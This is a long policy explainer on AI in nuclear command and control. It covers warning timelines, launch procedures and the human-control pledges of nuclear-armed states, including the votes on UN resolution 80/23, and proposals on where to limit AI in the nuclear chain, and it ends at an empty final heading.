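# Setting limits on AI in nuclear command and control, with hypersonic weapons and cyber interference

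## How does a warning become a nuclear launch order, and where does AI enter?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links that a state uses to detect an attack, decide on a response and send orders to its nuclear forces. Every nuclear-armed state has some version of it, and the United States has published the most about its own. The US system controls over 3,700 weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the record of a workshop with 30 specialists and officials.

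In the 1950s, the American air-defence network SAGE already used computers to process radar returns and guide interceptor aircraft. Newer programs learn from data, and the most recent can write and plan. Most of the large nuclear powers have said that people will make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, but states have not agreed which of the many earlier steps artificial intelligence (AI) may perform, or how reliable it must be. A limit on AI here is a threshold, meaning either a task that AI may not do or a measured level of performance that it must reach before it may do the task.

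### The parts of the system

Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count more than 250 components in the American system, including early warning systems, facilities, communication links and command posts. The Pentagon lists five functions for the system: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing the forces and managing them. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, distinguishes command and control, which is the president's exercise of authority over the weapons, from NC3, which is the equipment, procedures and people that carry it out. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, also warns that even the fullest official lists omit the many conventional sensors and networks that feed into the nuclear ones.

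The whole process follows the "always/never" design rule, which requires that the weapons always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise. These two requirements conflict. Extra radio paths and faster procedures help meet the first, while locks and cross-checks help meet the second but add delay.

Much of the equipment is decades old, and the Pentagon is now replacing it. The US Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites a budget estimate of $154 billion for running and modernising NC3 from 2025 through 2034. The question of AI has become practical largely because engineers are now choosing the software for the next few decades.

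### From a heat signature to an order

When a missile launches from a silo in Russia, American infrared satellites detect the heat of its engines within minutes. Software has helped with this step since the 1970s by separating missile plumes from background clutter. When the engines stop, the missile coasts through space, and ground radars in Alaska, Greenland, Britain, California and Massachusetts take over tracking once it has climbed above their horizon.

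Warning systems deliberately use both satellites and radar. This allows dual phenomenology, which means confirming an attack with, in the Congressional Research Service's words, "two independent information sources using different physical principles". Sunlight glinting off a cloud may trigger a satellite's infrared sensor but returns no radar echo, and a radar fault does not affect the infrared sensor. A false alarm can pass both tests only if two unrelated errors coincide.

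That independence applies only to the sensors. A single system, Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment, merges the two streams, and an error introduced after the merge can corrupt the whole picture, as a training tape did at the North American air defence command, NORAD, in 1979. Any AI that fuses sensor data would operate at or near this merge.

Officers then judge whether an attack is really under way. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes a series of scripted telephone conferences, the first of which is held to assess the warning data. If the evidence grows stronger, a missile attack conference is held to coordinate the response, and a final one to oversee the sending of orders. Hays, a former space policy adviser at the Pentagon, suggests the infrared satellites alone might be enough to wake the president. He asks how much weight officers should give to the newer, cheaper satellites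 now joining them, which have not passed the same nuclear certification.

The president, the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs (the country's most senior officer) and other commanders then join the call. According to the Congressional Research Service, the others describe the possible attack, give their assessment and explain the options, and the president may consult allies if the crisis allows it. A military aide stays close by with the "football", a briefcase that holds war plans and secure communications. The president alone decides which option, if any, to order. Most of the options come from a library of plans that officers prepared in advance, but planners at Strategic Command, the military headquarters for nuclear forces, can also tailor a more limited strike to the crisis.

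If the president chooses to strike, he proves his identity with codes from a card he carries. The command centre in the Pentagon, working with Strategic Command, then writes an Emergency Action Message, a short, encrypted order. It goes out over several paths at once, including satellites, ordinary radio and very-low-frequency signals from aircraft that trail long wire antennas. The very-low-frequency signals penetrate seawater, so submarines can receive the order without surfacing.

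Crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold. Two people must confirm and act independently, and no one person knows enough to complete the critical steps alone. Most weapons also have permissive action links, electronic locks that open only to an authenticated command. Hays points out that the designers meant these locks to slow the process down. Nobody can recall or disable a land-based missile in flight, although bombers can still turn back.

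### How few minutes remain

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) on the command of nuclear forces estimates that missiles from Russian territory could arrive in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines closer to the coast in perhaps half that time. If the United States wants to retaliate before the attack damages its weapons or its command system, it has to complete every step before the missiles arrive. Analysts estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes of that time to decide.

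| Step | Missile from Russia (about 30 minutes) | Missile from a submarine (about 15 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared detection | Within minutes of liftoff | Within minutes of liftoff |
| Radar confirmation | Mid-course, after the engines stop | Mid-course, with far less flight left |
| Assessment and conference | Between first warning and decision | The same work in a fraction of the time |
| President's decision | Under 10 minutes | Less again, possibly nothing |
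| Order, authentication and launch | Complete before minute 30 | Complete before minute 15 |

The analysts' estimate does not break down the time taken by the other steps, but subtraction gives a rough total. If the president has 10 minutes out of 30, the other steps take 20. With a 15-minute flight, the same procedure would launch American missiles at minute 20, five minutes after the first impact, even if the president decided instantly. To leave the president 5 minutes, officers and machines would have to complete the other steps in 10 minutes instead of 20. If the missile came from a submarine closer in and took 10 minutes to arrive, they would have to complete them in 5 to leave the president the same time.

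These are round numbers, and the real procedures are probably flexible. In a crisis, for instance, the senior officers may already be on the call. Still, the submarine case best shows the system's weakness, and Hays speaks of "only minutes" of warning there.

### Launch on warning, and the case against it

The 30-minute deadline exists because of the option to launch on warning, which means launching a retaliatory strike after an attack is detected but before it lands. A state that intends to absorb the attack first, which planners call riding it out, may still face terrible pressure, but it doesn't face that deadline. Shanahan notes that in some scenarios leaders would have days or weeks to deliberate.

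The United States is deliberately vague about how it would respond to a nuclear attack. According to Hays, its plans include launching on unambiguous warning, launching after the first detonations and riding out the attack, and it does not disclose which it favours. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* explains that US forces are always ready to launch promptly if warning of an attack comes in and the president authorises a response.

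The case for keeping launch on warning dates from the Cold War fear of a first strike, an attack meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces or its command before it can retaliate. Missile silos do not move, and the attacker knows where they are. If the defender fires in time, the attacker hits empty silos and suffers retaliation anyway. On this reasoning, launch on warning supports strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear-armed state gains by striking first in a crisis or by racing to build more weapons.

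The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) cites analysts outside government who question the prompt-launch option because haste could lead to an accidental launch. They have a good point about the weapons, since submarines at sea would survive a first strike on the silos and could retaliate later. Command is the harder problem, because submarines can deter an attack only if valid orders can reach them. Cortino and Murphy report that experts often doubt how well the communication links would hold up after an attack. The need for launch on warning therefore depends more on whether a president or successor could still give orders the next day than on how many missiles survive.

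Russia keeps a similar option. Under its published nuclear policy, revised in November 2024, Russia could use nuclear weapons if it receives reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against itself or its allies. It also reportedly still has Perimeter, a Soviet-era system for passing on launch orders if an attack kills the leadership.

China, by contrast, historically pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, kept most warheads apart from their missiles and planned to retaliate after absorbing a strike. The US Department of Defense, in its recent annual reports on Chinese forces, describes a move towards "early warning counterstrike", with infrared satellites, large radars and silo-based missiles that China could launch before an attack lands. The department infers this from Chinese hardware, exercises and military writing, and Beijing has not declared such a policy. If the inference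 is right, a third large power is taking on the same deadline for deciding whether to launch, with a newer warning system and less experience of its errors.

### What counts as AI, and where the human stands

"AI" covers programs that differ a great deal in how they fail.

The oldest kind follows fixed rules, which a programmer writes as if/then statements such as "if a heat source this bright climbs along this path, report a launch". The same input always gives the same output, and an engineer can trace the reason. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes missile warning as a rule-based system that identifies a launch and its trajectory, then passes the result to human operators to validate. It adds that nuclear planners have historically preferred software whose reasoning they can see and verify.

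A trained classifier learns from many images or signals that developers have labelled, then sorts new ones, such as missile launchers in satellite photographs or odd readings in early warning data. It can pick up patterns too messy to write down as rules. But developers can't simply read the rule it has learned, and it may fail when real conditions differ from its training data. That is a problem for nuclear warning because no nuclear missile attack has ever happened, so there are no real examples to train on.

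Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, generate text in response to a request. They could summarise intelligence or draft military options, and as "agents" they can carry out a series of steps on their own. They may also produce false statements that sound confident. This matters for setting thresholds because there is no agreed right answer against which to score a draft of military options, whereas engineers can inspect a fixed rule line by line and measure a classifier's error rate on test cases.

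A second set of terms describes the person's role. With a human *in* the loop, the system cannot act until someone authorises the action. With a human *on* the loop, it acts by itself, but someone can step in to stop it. With the human *out* of the loop, it acts without any human involvement. The American launch process, as described above, has people in the loop at every critical juncture. A program that reroutes messages around a jammed satellite might reasonably run with someone on the loop, because waiting for permission would defeat its purpose. One NC3 system can therefore contain several of these arrangements, so the phrase "human in the loop" is unclear unless it refers to a specific action.

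### What is publicly known about AI in NC3

The best evidence concerns early warning and sensor processing. Besides the rule-based detection of launches, Mishra and Reiner describe Pathfinder, a NORAD tool that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. These data were previously kept in separate systems, and operators can now assess threats faster. This account, which relies on a 2021 report, describes a shared picture for operators, not the formal judgment that a missile attack is under way.

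The specialists at the Federation of American Scientists' workshop broadly agreed that AI is already used in parts of NC3, mainly in early warning and signal processing. The federation's policy memo, *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, also mentions its use in maintaining the warhead stockpile.

Shanahan knows of nothing to suggest that the United States or any other nuclear power plans to build AI directly into its NC3 or its official decision-making procedures. This appears to contradict the workshop's record, but the two seem mostly to differ in what they mean by AI. The record includes rule-based "classic AI", which has been in NC3 for decades, and describes the United States as likely to be exploring machine learning as well. Shanahan seems to mean newer, learning systems. Both accounts are consistent with older automation throughout the warning chain and trained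 models at its edges. Neither supports a claim that a language model advises anyone on a nuclear strike, and the workshop's organisers found it unclear from public reporting whether NC3 contains any generative AI.

For the other tasks the evidence gets weaker:

- **Maintenance.** Mishra and Reiner list the prediction of equipment failures among existing uses, and the workshop considered it low-risk. Neither names a particular nuclear system that depends on it.
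- **Cyber defence.** Hays cites a Pentagon research agency, DARPA, which is developing software agents to defend critical military networks by themselves. This is research, and not specific to NC3.
- **Planning and decision support.** Hays imagines tools that simulate an adversary's reactions to each American move in near real time. He presents them as a possibility.

It is easier to document what officials intend to do with AI than how they use it now. In 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop. Mishra and Reiner contrast this with the Pentagon's 2018 nuclear policy review, which did not mention AI directly. The next generation of nuclear communications satellites will also allow for AI. But Hays finds no explicit American decision to put AI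 into the critical decision points of NC3, and the workshop's participants thought much of the current equipment was too old to run AI.

AI is attractive here because it could give the president more time to decide. It cannot lengthen a missile's flight, so it would have to shorten the other steps. If better software cut detection, assessment and transmission from 20 minutes to 15, the president would have 15 minutes instead of 10. Hays thinks that clearer warning data could allow longer conferences with more people. Some of the workshop's participants feared instead that quick machine analysis would encourage quick decisions and use up the time saved. They also observed that a state can gain decision time in other ways, including by changing its doctrine. Giving up launch on warning would remove the deadline without any new software, but the state would still need a command system that could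 survive an attack.

AI may reach the president's conference indirectly. Shanahan considers its use in neighbouring systems all but certain, citing Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing surveillance imagery, and the language models that federal agencies are now trying out. A summary that an analyst drafted with such a model for another purpose can end up in an intelligence assessment and then in a nuclear option. The officials who rely on it may not know that AI was involved.

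## What have nuclear-armed states promised about human control?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly said that people will keep control of nuclear weapons. Their promises sound alike, but some cover only the leader's final decision, while others also cover the warnings and assessments that a leader would rely on. The difference matters because states are more likely to use AI to produce those warnings and assessments than to let it give the launch order.

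The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects these statements and describes "a broad but loose consensus" among the seven states. At that point, the states had not agreed on definitions or guidelines for using AI in nuclear operations, and the major nuclear powers were not actively discussing how to put the principle into practice.

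### The wording of each commitment

Governments made several of these statements for the review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1970 treaty that recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. The Blueprint for Action comes from a 2024 summit in South Korea on the responsible military use of AI.

| Date | Source | What it promises or affirms | Legal force | Scope |
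|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Britain, Defence AI Strategy | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times | National policy | The weapons |
| August 2022 | US, Britain and France, working paper for the NPT review conference | Human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use | Joint political pledge | Warning, assessment, decision and orders |
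| October 2022 | US, Nuclear Posture Review | A human "in the loop" for every action "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | Policy of one administration | Warning, assessment, decision and orders |
| 2024 | Blueprint for Action, with the US, Britain, France and Pakistan among its supporters | Repeats the 2022 working paper's formula | Non-binding summit document | Warning, assessment, decision and orders |
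| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Joint political statement | The decision |
| Fiscal 2025 | US Congress, section 1638 of the defence act | AI should not compromise "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | US statute, as a statement of policy | Carrying out the decision |
| After December 2024 | Pakistan, submission to the UN | Support for "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Political statement | Decisions on use |
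| November 2025 | China, arms control white paper | Humans take "ultimate responsibility" and control "all relevant weapons systems" | National policy | Weapons systems |
| February 2026 | India, Conference on Disarmament | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Political statement | Decisions, perhaps including some short of use |
| 2026 | US, NPT national report | A human "in the loop", "in all cases", for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Political statement | Informing and executing |
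| 2026 | Russia, NPT national report | Human judgment plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Political statement | The whole field, in general terms |
| 2026 | France, NPT national report | Recalls the August 2022 pledge | Political statement | As in August 2022 |

The Russian wording comes from an unofficial machine translation, so its finer shades shouldn't carry much weight.

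Only section 1638 is law, but Congress wrote it as a statement of policy, with the verb "should", and no foreign government could enforce it. The Arms Control Association lists no later act of Congress on the subject. The other commitments are political, so a government can reword or drop them without anyone else's consent.

The United States has reworded its promise. In 2022 the Biden administration promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The Trump administration's 2026 report keeps the human in the loop "in all cases" but omits the phrase about critical actions. The change could strengthen the promise, since officials can no longer exempt a step by calling it uncritical. It could also weaken the promise, since a single officer somewhere in the process of informing the president might satisfy it. The Arms Control Association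 treats the report as a reaffirmation of the earlier policy, which is probably what its drafters intended.

### Testing the words on an attack assessment

In a hypothetical case, a trained model produces the attack assessment itself from the satellite and radar data. The assessment includes the number of missiles in the air, where they came from, where they are heading, and a 96% probability that the attack is real. It goes to the conference of senior officers, and the president has a few minutes to decide.

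The Biden–Xi statement clearly rules out a machine that orders a nuclear strike, but very little else. A system in which a model interprets the sensor data complies as long as a person still makes "the decision to use nuclear weapons", even if no officer has looked at the data or the model has discarded a radar track that contradicted its conclusion.

In the 2022 working paper, the United States, Britain and France also promised human control over the steps critical to informing a decision to use nuclear weapons. Few things are more critical to the president's decision than an attack assessment, so the promise covers it. The three states would break that promise if the model sent its assessment to the president without a person in between.

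It is less clear what would satisfy the commitment. Suppose an officer must approve the assessment before it goes forward, but she sees only the model's conclusion and has 30 seconds to decide. She is involved, and she has formal control, since nothing moves without her. But the working paper's wording doesn't address whether she could ever reject the assessment on good grounds.

The American phrase "in the loop" doesn't help much either. The Pentagon's 2012 definition, which the Arms Control Association quotes, covers weapons that need a human operator to select specific targets and authorise an attack on them, but an attack assessment doesn't select targets. Applying the definition to assessments would mean rewriting it as a rule such as "no assessment leaves the warning centre until an officer has checked it against the sensor data". None of the commitments in the table contains such a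 rule.

The word "critical" is also hard to apply. A more modest model might only choose which of many infrared detections to show the officers. Its makers might call it a support tool, but if it leaves out a real launch, or the evidence that an apparent launch is false, nobody further along can correct the mistake, so on a sensible reading the filtering is critical. An intelligence summary that an analyst drafted with a language model weeks before the crisis is harder to classify, though it may shape how everyone interprets the warning.

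In the working paper, the three governments presumably mean that people must validate the results of steps that machines perform. A very strict reading would rule out even the decades-old software that filters clutter out of the infrared data before anyone sees it, and few people would want an officer to do that by eye. The looser reading seems reasonable, but the value of the promise then depends on how well people validate the results.

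The narrow wording has some merit. It is the only wording in the table that two rival nuclear powers affirmed together, and it is clear what would violate it. A broader promise might have required China and the United States to discuss how their warning systems work, which both would be reluctant to do. But a narrow promise does not protect against a leader who decides freely but on false information.

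Most of the other statements would also permit the model. Section 1638 concerns the execution of a decision, and the assessment comes before it. China's white paper refers to "weapons systems", which may not include a warning system, and to preventing "unauthorized actions". If a leader orders a strike because of a false assessment, the strike is still authorised. Britain's 2022 strategy promises political control "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which does not rule out AI in any supporting role. Russia's "decisive role" for human judgment is compatible with a large role for machines.

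India's February 2026 statement is a little wider, since "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" could include raising alert levels or moving warheads. Its next statement was narrower. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports that Manish Tewari, an Indian member of parliament, told a UN disarmament meeting on 19 October that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans". He also acknowledged that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions". The two versions show how easily the scope shifts from one speech to the next, but they don't establish a change of policy.

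The states also disagree about which terms a more exact promise should use. Pakistan supports "meaningful human control" and urges the nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. Russia opposes using that term in international agreements because it has no clear definition in international law, and objects to "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability" for the same reason. Russia is right that the terms are vague, but anyone setting a measurable standard for the attack-assessment model would need to define at least some of them. Russia's own phrase, "a decisive role", is no easier to measure.

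### Israel and North Korea

The Arms Control Association lists no commitment from Israel or North Korea. Israel could hardly make one without abandoning its long-standing policy of neither confirming nor denying that it has nuclear weapons, as The Times of Israel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of weapons* explains.

North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces, by contrast, provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the country's command system. "Automatic" may mean only that officers have standing orders to fire, not that a machine would make the choice. Either way, the law allows a launch without a new decision by the leader.

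### Resolution 80/23

In December 2025 the world's governments voted for the first time on a common standard for human control. In resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that contain AI, until nuclear weapons no longer exist.

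The Assembly also urged the nuclear-weapon states to publish policies and doctrines that put this into practice, if they have not already done so. These should make clear that AI systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". States would then report on their measures voluntarily, within the limits of national security. The Assembly's reasons, given in the preamble, are that AI might distort the information decision-makers receive, shorten the time they have to act, or produce false outputs.

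For the attack-assessment model, the resolution has a broader scope than the 2022 working paper but sets a looser standard. It covers the whole command system, including its non-critical parts, but a person *on* the loop might well count as "oversight".

The resolution isn't legally binding. Mexico led the drafting, and its delegate told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that the text created no new mechanism and cost nothing. He argued that the Assembly had to begin addressing the problem because inaction raised the risk of catastrophe (United Nations, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025, automatic transcript).

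The Assembly adopted the text on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents, six of which have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The other three were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to a January 2026 analysis from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

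The United States, Britain and France voted against a principle very close to the one they had put forward in 2022. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), a statement on behalf of all three, objects that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, then restates the 2022 pledge.

RSIS summarises the reasons that some of the others gave. Russia considered it premature for the Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves. China abstained, although its reasoning resembled that of the other nuclear-weapon states. Pakistan argued that the text was too narrow, because AI also creates nuclear risks outside command and control, and that it overlooked differences in how states run these systems and what they disclose about them. Israel and North Korea apparently offered no reasons, as Reaching Critical Will's *Draft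 Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) does not list either among the states that explained their votes in committee.

The Western complaint about benefits is partly justified, because the resolution mentions AI as a possible aid to disarmament but doesn't mention that it might reduce false alarms. States without nuclear weapons raised similar concerns. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), also an automatic transcript, Japan said it had abstained because of the need to balance risks and opportunities. Switzerland thought the text could have done more to show how AI might help prevent nuclear war. It also objected to the preamble's list of AI's technical weaknesses, which it thought mixed general digital risks with risks specific to AI.

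Switzerland nevertheless voted in favour, and Japan didn't vote against, so the missing benefits can't fully explain the three Western votes. RSIS suggests that the nuclear-weapon states wanted to guard against the expectations that even a non-binding text can create. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, likewise concludes that they wanted to avoid future commitments that might constrain them. The votes on individual paragraphs fit this explanation. Reaching Critical Will records that eight states opposed even the paragraph that put the subject on the Assembly's provisional agenda for the following year.

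The American vote also followed a broader change of policy. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States opposed a wider resolution on military AI in the same session, after supporting a similar one in 2024. The US delegation warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". It was objecting to the UN's role as a regulator, so the same objection would apply to a nuclear resolution however Mexico had worded it.

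The three governments may also have disliked the request to publish doctrine. A detailed account of where people check warning data could reveal something about how a state plans to respond to an attack, which the United States prefers to keep vague. This is an inference, since none of the three gave it as a reason.

The votes of the nuclear-armed states are better evidence that they don't want others to define human control for them than of what they intend to build. A state can oppose a UN text and still keep people in its own launch process, and three of the opponents repeated their promise to do so in the statement that explained their vote. Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, a civil-society publication on the committee's work, see "grave danger" in the votes of these states and their allies, but that seems too strong a reading of the governments'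 intentions.

Some supporters were dissatisfied for the opposite reason. Egypt regretted that the drafters had given up much of the text's original ambition in order to win over the nuclear-weapon states, which still refused to support it. Switzerland pointed out that the text didn't deal with what is specific to human control over nuclear weapons and was vague about the work to follow. Switzerland's criticism of the resolution is probably the most useful, because even if every nuclear-armed state had voted yes, officials would still not know whether an officer's 30-second approval of an AI assessment was enough human control.

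### The meetings of 2026

The NPT review conference in the spring of 2026 could have produced a common text, since the treaty's members include China and Russia as well as the three Western nuclear powers. But they adopt a final document only by consensus, and the two previous conferences had ended without agreement. At the opening of the 2026 conference, UN Secretary-General António Guterres repeated that humanity must never cede control over nuclear weapons, according to RTTNews' *Number Of Nuclear Warheads On The Rise, UN Chief Warns* (2026).

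This one also ended without consensus, in May, a failure mentioned in a Japanese-led resolution that the Assembly's disarmament committee adopted in October, according to Jiji Press (2026). The American, Russian and French commitments of that year therefore remain in three separate national reports, each worded differently. New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, had expired in February without a replacement, leaving the two countries with no arms control treaty between them, as UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026) notes.

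Resolution 80/23 put AI in nuclear command on the provisional agenda of the UN General Assembly's 2026 session, and India addressed the subject there in October. It is unclear whether the disarmament committee voted on a follow-up text.

The year's last collective call for human control came from states that have no nuclear weapons. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, forbids its members to develop, possess or use such weapons. Its 75 parties held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December. According to an Associated Press report published by WPXI, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, the parties warned that AI and other new technologies in nuclear command and early warning systems "could elevate the risks associated with nuclear weapons" and called on the nuclear-armed states to ensure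 human control.

The parties named early warning, a stage that the Biden–Xi statement leaves out. But their treaty binds only its members, and all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

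## Where could a line on AI be drawn?

A limit more exact than the existing promises would have to state which tasks AI may do, with what kind of software and under what conditions. More than 60 specialists from government, industry and research met in Washington in February 2026 to discuss the problem. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), they advised specifying the function, the system and the human role before judging the risk.

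### The chain, task by task

The time left for checking matters more than how advanced the software is. A program that predicts when a missile part will fail gives mechanics days or weeks to inspect it. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official now at MIT, rates such work as useful and low-risk in a background paper for the meeting. He thinks it might also prevent errors like those the US Air Force made in handling nuclear weapons in 2007. He puts the routine updating of cryptographic keys in the same category, but that task deserves more caution because a crew with the wrong keys couldn't authenticate a genuine order and might find out only when one arrived.

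The meeting's organisers favour using AI in cyber defence to find vulnerabilities, which people can examine before changing anything. A program that cuts connections by itself is riskier, because it could cut a working warning link before anyone noticed. According to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon is already bringing AI into NC3 cybersecurity, though its main interest is in planning, intelligence and office work.

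Specialists disagree most about early warning. Long thinks AI could help assess an attack faster by comparing sensor data with past launches and adding intelligence on the adversary's readiness. He expects the risk of a false alarm to be modest compared with that of today's semi-automated process. Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, is less confident. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) discusses the training tape that caused the 1979 false alarm at NORAD. A realistic tape contains all the data that a real attack would produce, so an AI that relied only on those data would almost certainly have reported an attack.

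Lin has the better argument about any model that receives only the merged data. An officer can telephone a radar station to check its readings, but the model has only its inputs. Long's extra intelligence also has a drawback. If the model treats a faint signal as more suspicious because the adversary is on alert, the sensors no longer provide an independent check on suspicions raised by the crisis.

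The United States already has a decision aid for the president, a binder called the Nuclear Decision Handbook. Long imagines replacing it step by step, first with the same pages on a tablet, then with a version that adds three-dimensional displays and links to databases. Later versions might predict what the president wants to know, and finally recommend courses of action. He thinks each step probably adds risk. The clearest change comes when the software begins to make these predictions, because it then also determines what the president doesn't see.

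Much American targeting, both nuclear and conventional, depends on satellite images, and the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already uses machine learning for much of its initial processing of them. Long says this may reduce the risk of mistakes like the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. He is much more wary of software that redesigns an attack while it is under way, for example by assigning a second missile to a target after the first fails. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, would ban more. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), he opposes letting AI-assisted software select targets, either in war plans or during a nuclear war.

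Once the president has decided, AI could route the order around damaged links. Crews can detect a forged order by its codes, but the codes can't help them detect that an order was sent and never arrived.

Most proposals would ban machines from releasing weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* calls automated retaliatory launch highly risky and advises states to avoid it. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, suggests an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. Even Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, who wants more AI in planning, would not let it decide on targets or courses of action. His *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026) treats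 AI output as one input among several.

| Task | What AI could add | How it could fail | Could a person catch it in time? | Proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance and logistics | Earlier repairs, fewer handling errors | Misses a worn part, sends out wrong keys | Usually, over days or weeks | Long and Lin would allow it |
| Cyber defence | Faster discovery of flaws and intrusions | Misses an intruder, cuts a working link | Yes for flaws, often not for automatic responses | Federation of American Scientists favours the search for flaws |
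| Sensor processing | Better separation of missiles from clutter | Drops a real launch, flags a false one | Yes, if officers have the raw data and a second kind of sensor | Long sees a benefit |
| Fusing sensor data | One picture, with added intelligence | Spreads one bad input through the whole picture | Only by going back to the separate sensors | Long sees a benefit, Lin warns of false confidence |
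| Attack assessment | A quicker estimate | Gives a confident false alarm, misses an attack | Within minutes, and only with independent evidence | Kimball would keep it disconnected from launch |
| Generating and ranking options | More options, predicted reactions | Gives plausible bad advice, omits a good option | Possibly in advance, hardly in a crisis | Peters would allow it as one input, Lin considers it unsuitable |
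| Targeting | Sorted images, better routes | Picks a wrong or outdated target | Yes for prepared plans, hardly in real time | Kimball would ban target selection, Long would allow help with planning |
| Transmitting orders | A working path through damaged links | Delays or loses an order | A forgery yes, a missing order perhaps not | Long rates it lower-risk |
| Releasing weapons | Retaliation after the leaders are dead | Starts a nuclear war by mistake | No | Kimball and the Nuclear Threat Initiative oppose automated launch |

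### A ban on machine launch, and the problem of delegation

The narrowest line forbids machines from ordering a nuclear strike. Chris McGuire, a former White House and State Department official, suggested a pledge of this kind inside the US government in 2021, and recalls that Pentagon colleagues found the idea odd. On ChinaTalk's podcast *Nukes and AI*, he calls the broader slogan "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong" because he expects AI to help greatly with detection and early warning. A ban on machine launch has little military downside and is easy to explain. Members of the US Congress introduced a bill in 2023 that would have barred the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system.

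But the ban, like the Biden–Xi statement, does little about bad information. It would permit a chain that Lin describes, with no people between the satellites and a high-confidence recommendation to the national leader.

The ban also leaves open which human must decide, and how often. McGuire's firm line covers the first use of nuclear weapons. After that, he expects people to delegate many decisions, and thinks AI might make some of them. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control director at the National Security Council, describes a scenario in which a president approves a single strike option and autonomous weapons already in the region then find and hit the targets, without anyone approving each strike. The United States has no nuclear delivery systems with that kind of autonomy, and McGuire would be comfortable with a separate ban on such systems. Su and colleagues add that this ban might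 have to cover every platform that can carry either nuclear or conventional arms, because a state could otherwise call its system conventional.

Delegation to people raises a similar problem. A government that fears losing its leaders can authorise lower commanders to launch, or ensure that a civilian successor can take over. According to Long, the United States has done both at various times. Delegation makes retaliation more certain, but it also gives more people the power to start a nuclear war. Vaddi reads the statutory phrase "positive human actions" to mean that a theatre commander with delegated authority must also be in the loop. On that reading, the human requirement applies wherever authority is delegated, but the statute doesn't specify how far down the chain of command that can be.

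### Extending the ban to assessment and advice

Kimball wants states to build in "firebreaks", technical barriers that stop any action leading to nuclear use unless a person approves it. Under his proposal, algorithms that assist early warning would have no physical connection to launch authority.

This would prevent a software fault from launching a missile directly, but it wouldn't stop a model's false assessment from reaching the president by telephone, which could lead to a launch. His ban on AI-assisted target selection, by contrast, may forbid too much. If "selection" includes sorting the satellite images from which planners choose targets, the United States is already in breach.

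A full ban on AI in assessment and recommendation would close the gap in the warning chain. It would need a definition of assessment, since software has filtered infrared data for decades. One workable test is whether an officer can still see what the software removed, because if she can't, the software has made part of the assessment for her.

### What would count as human control?

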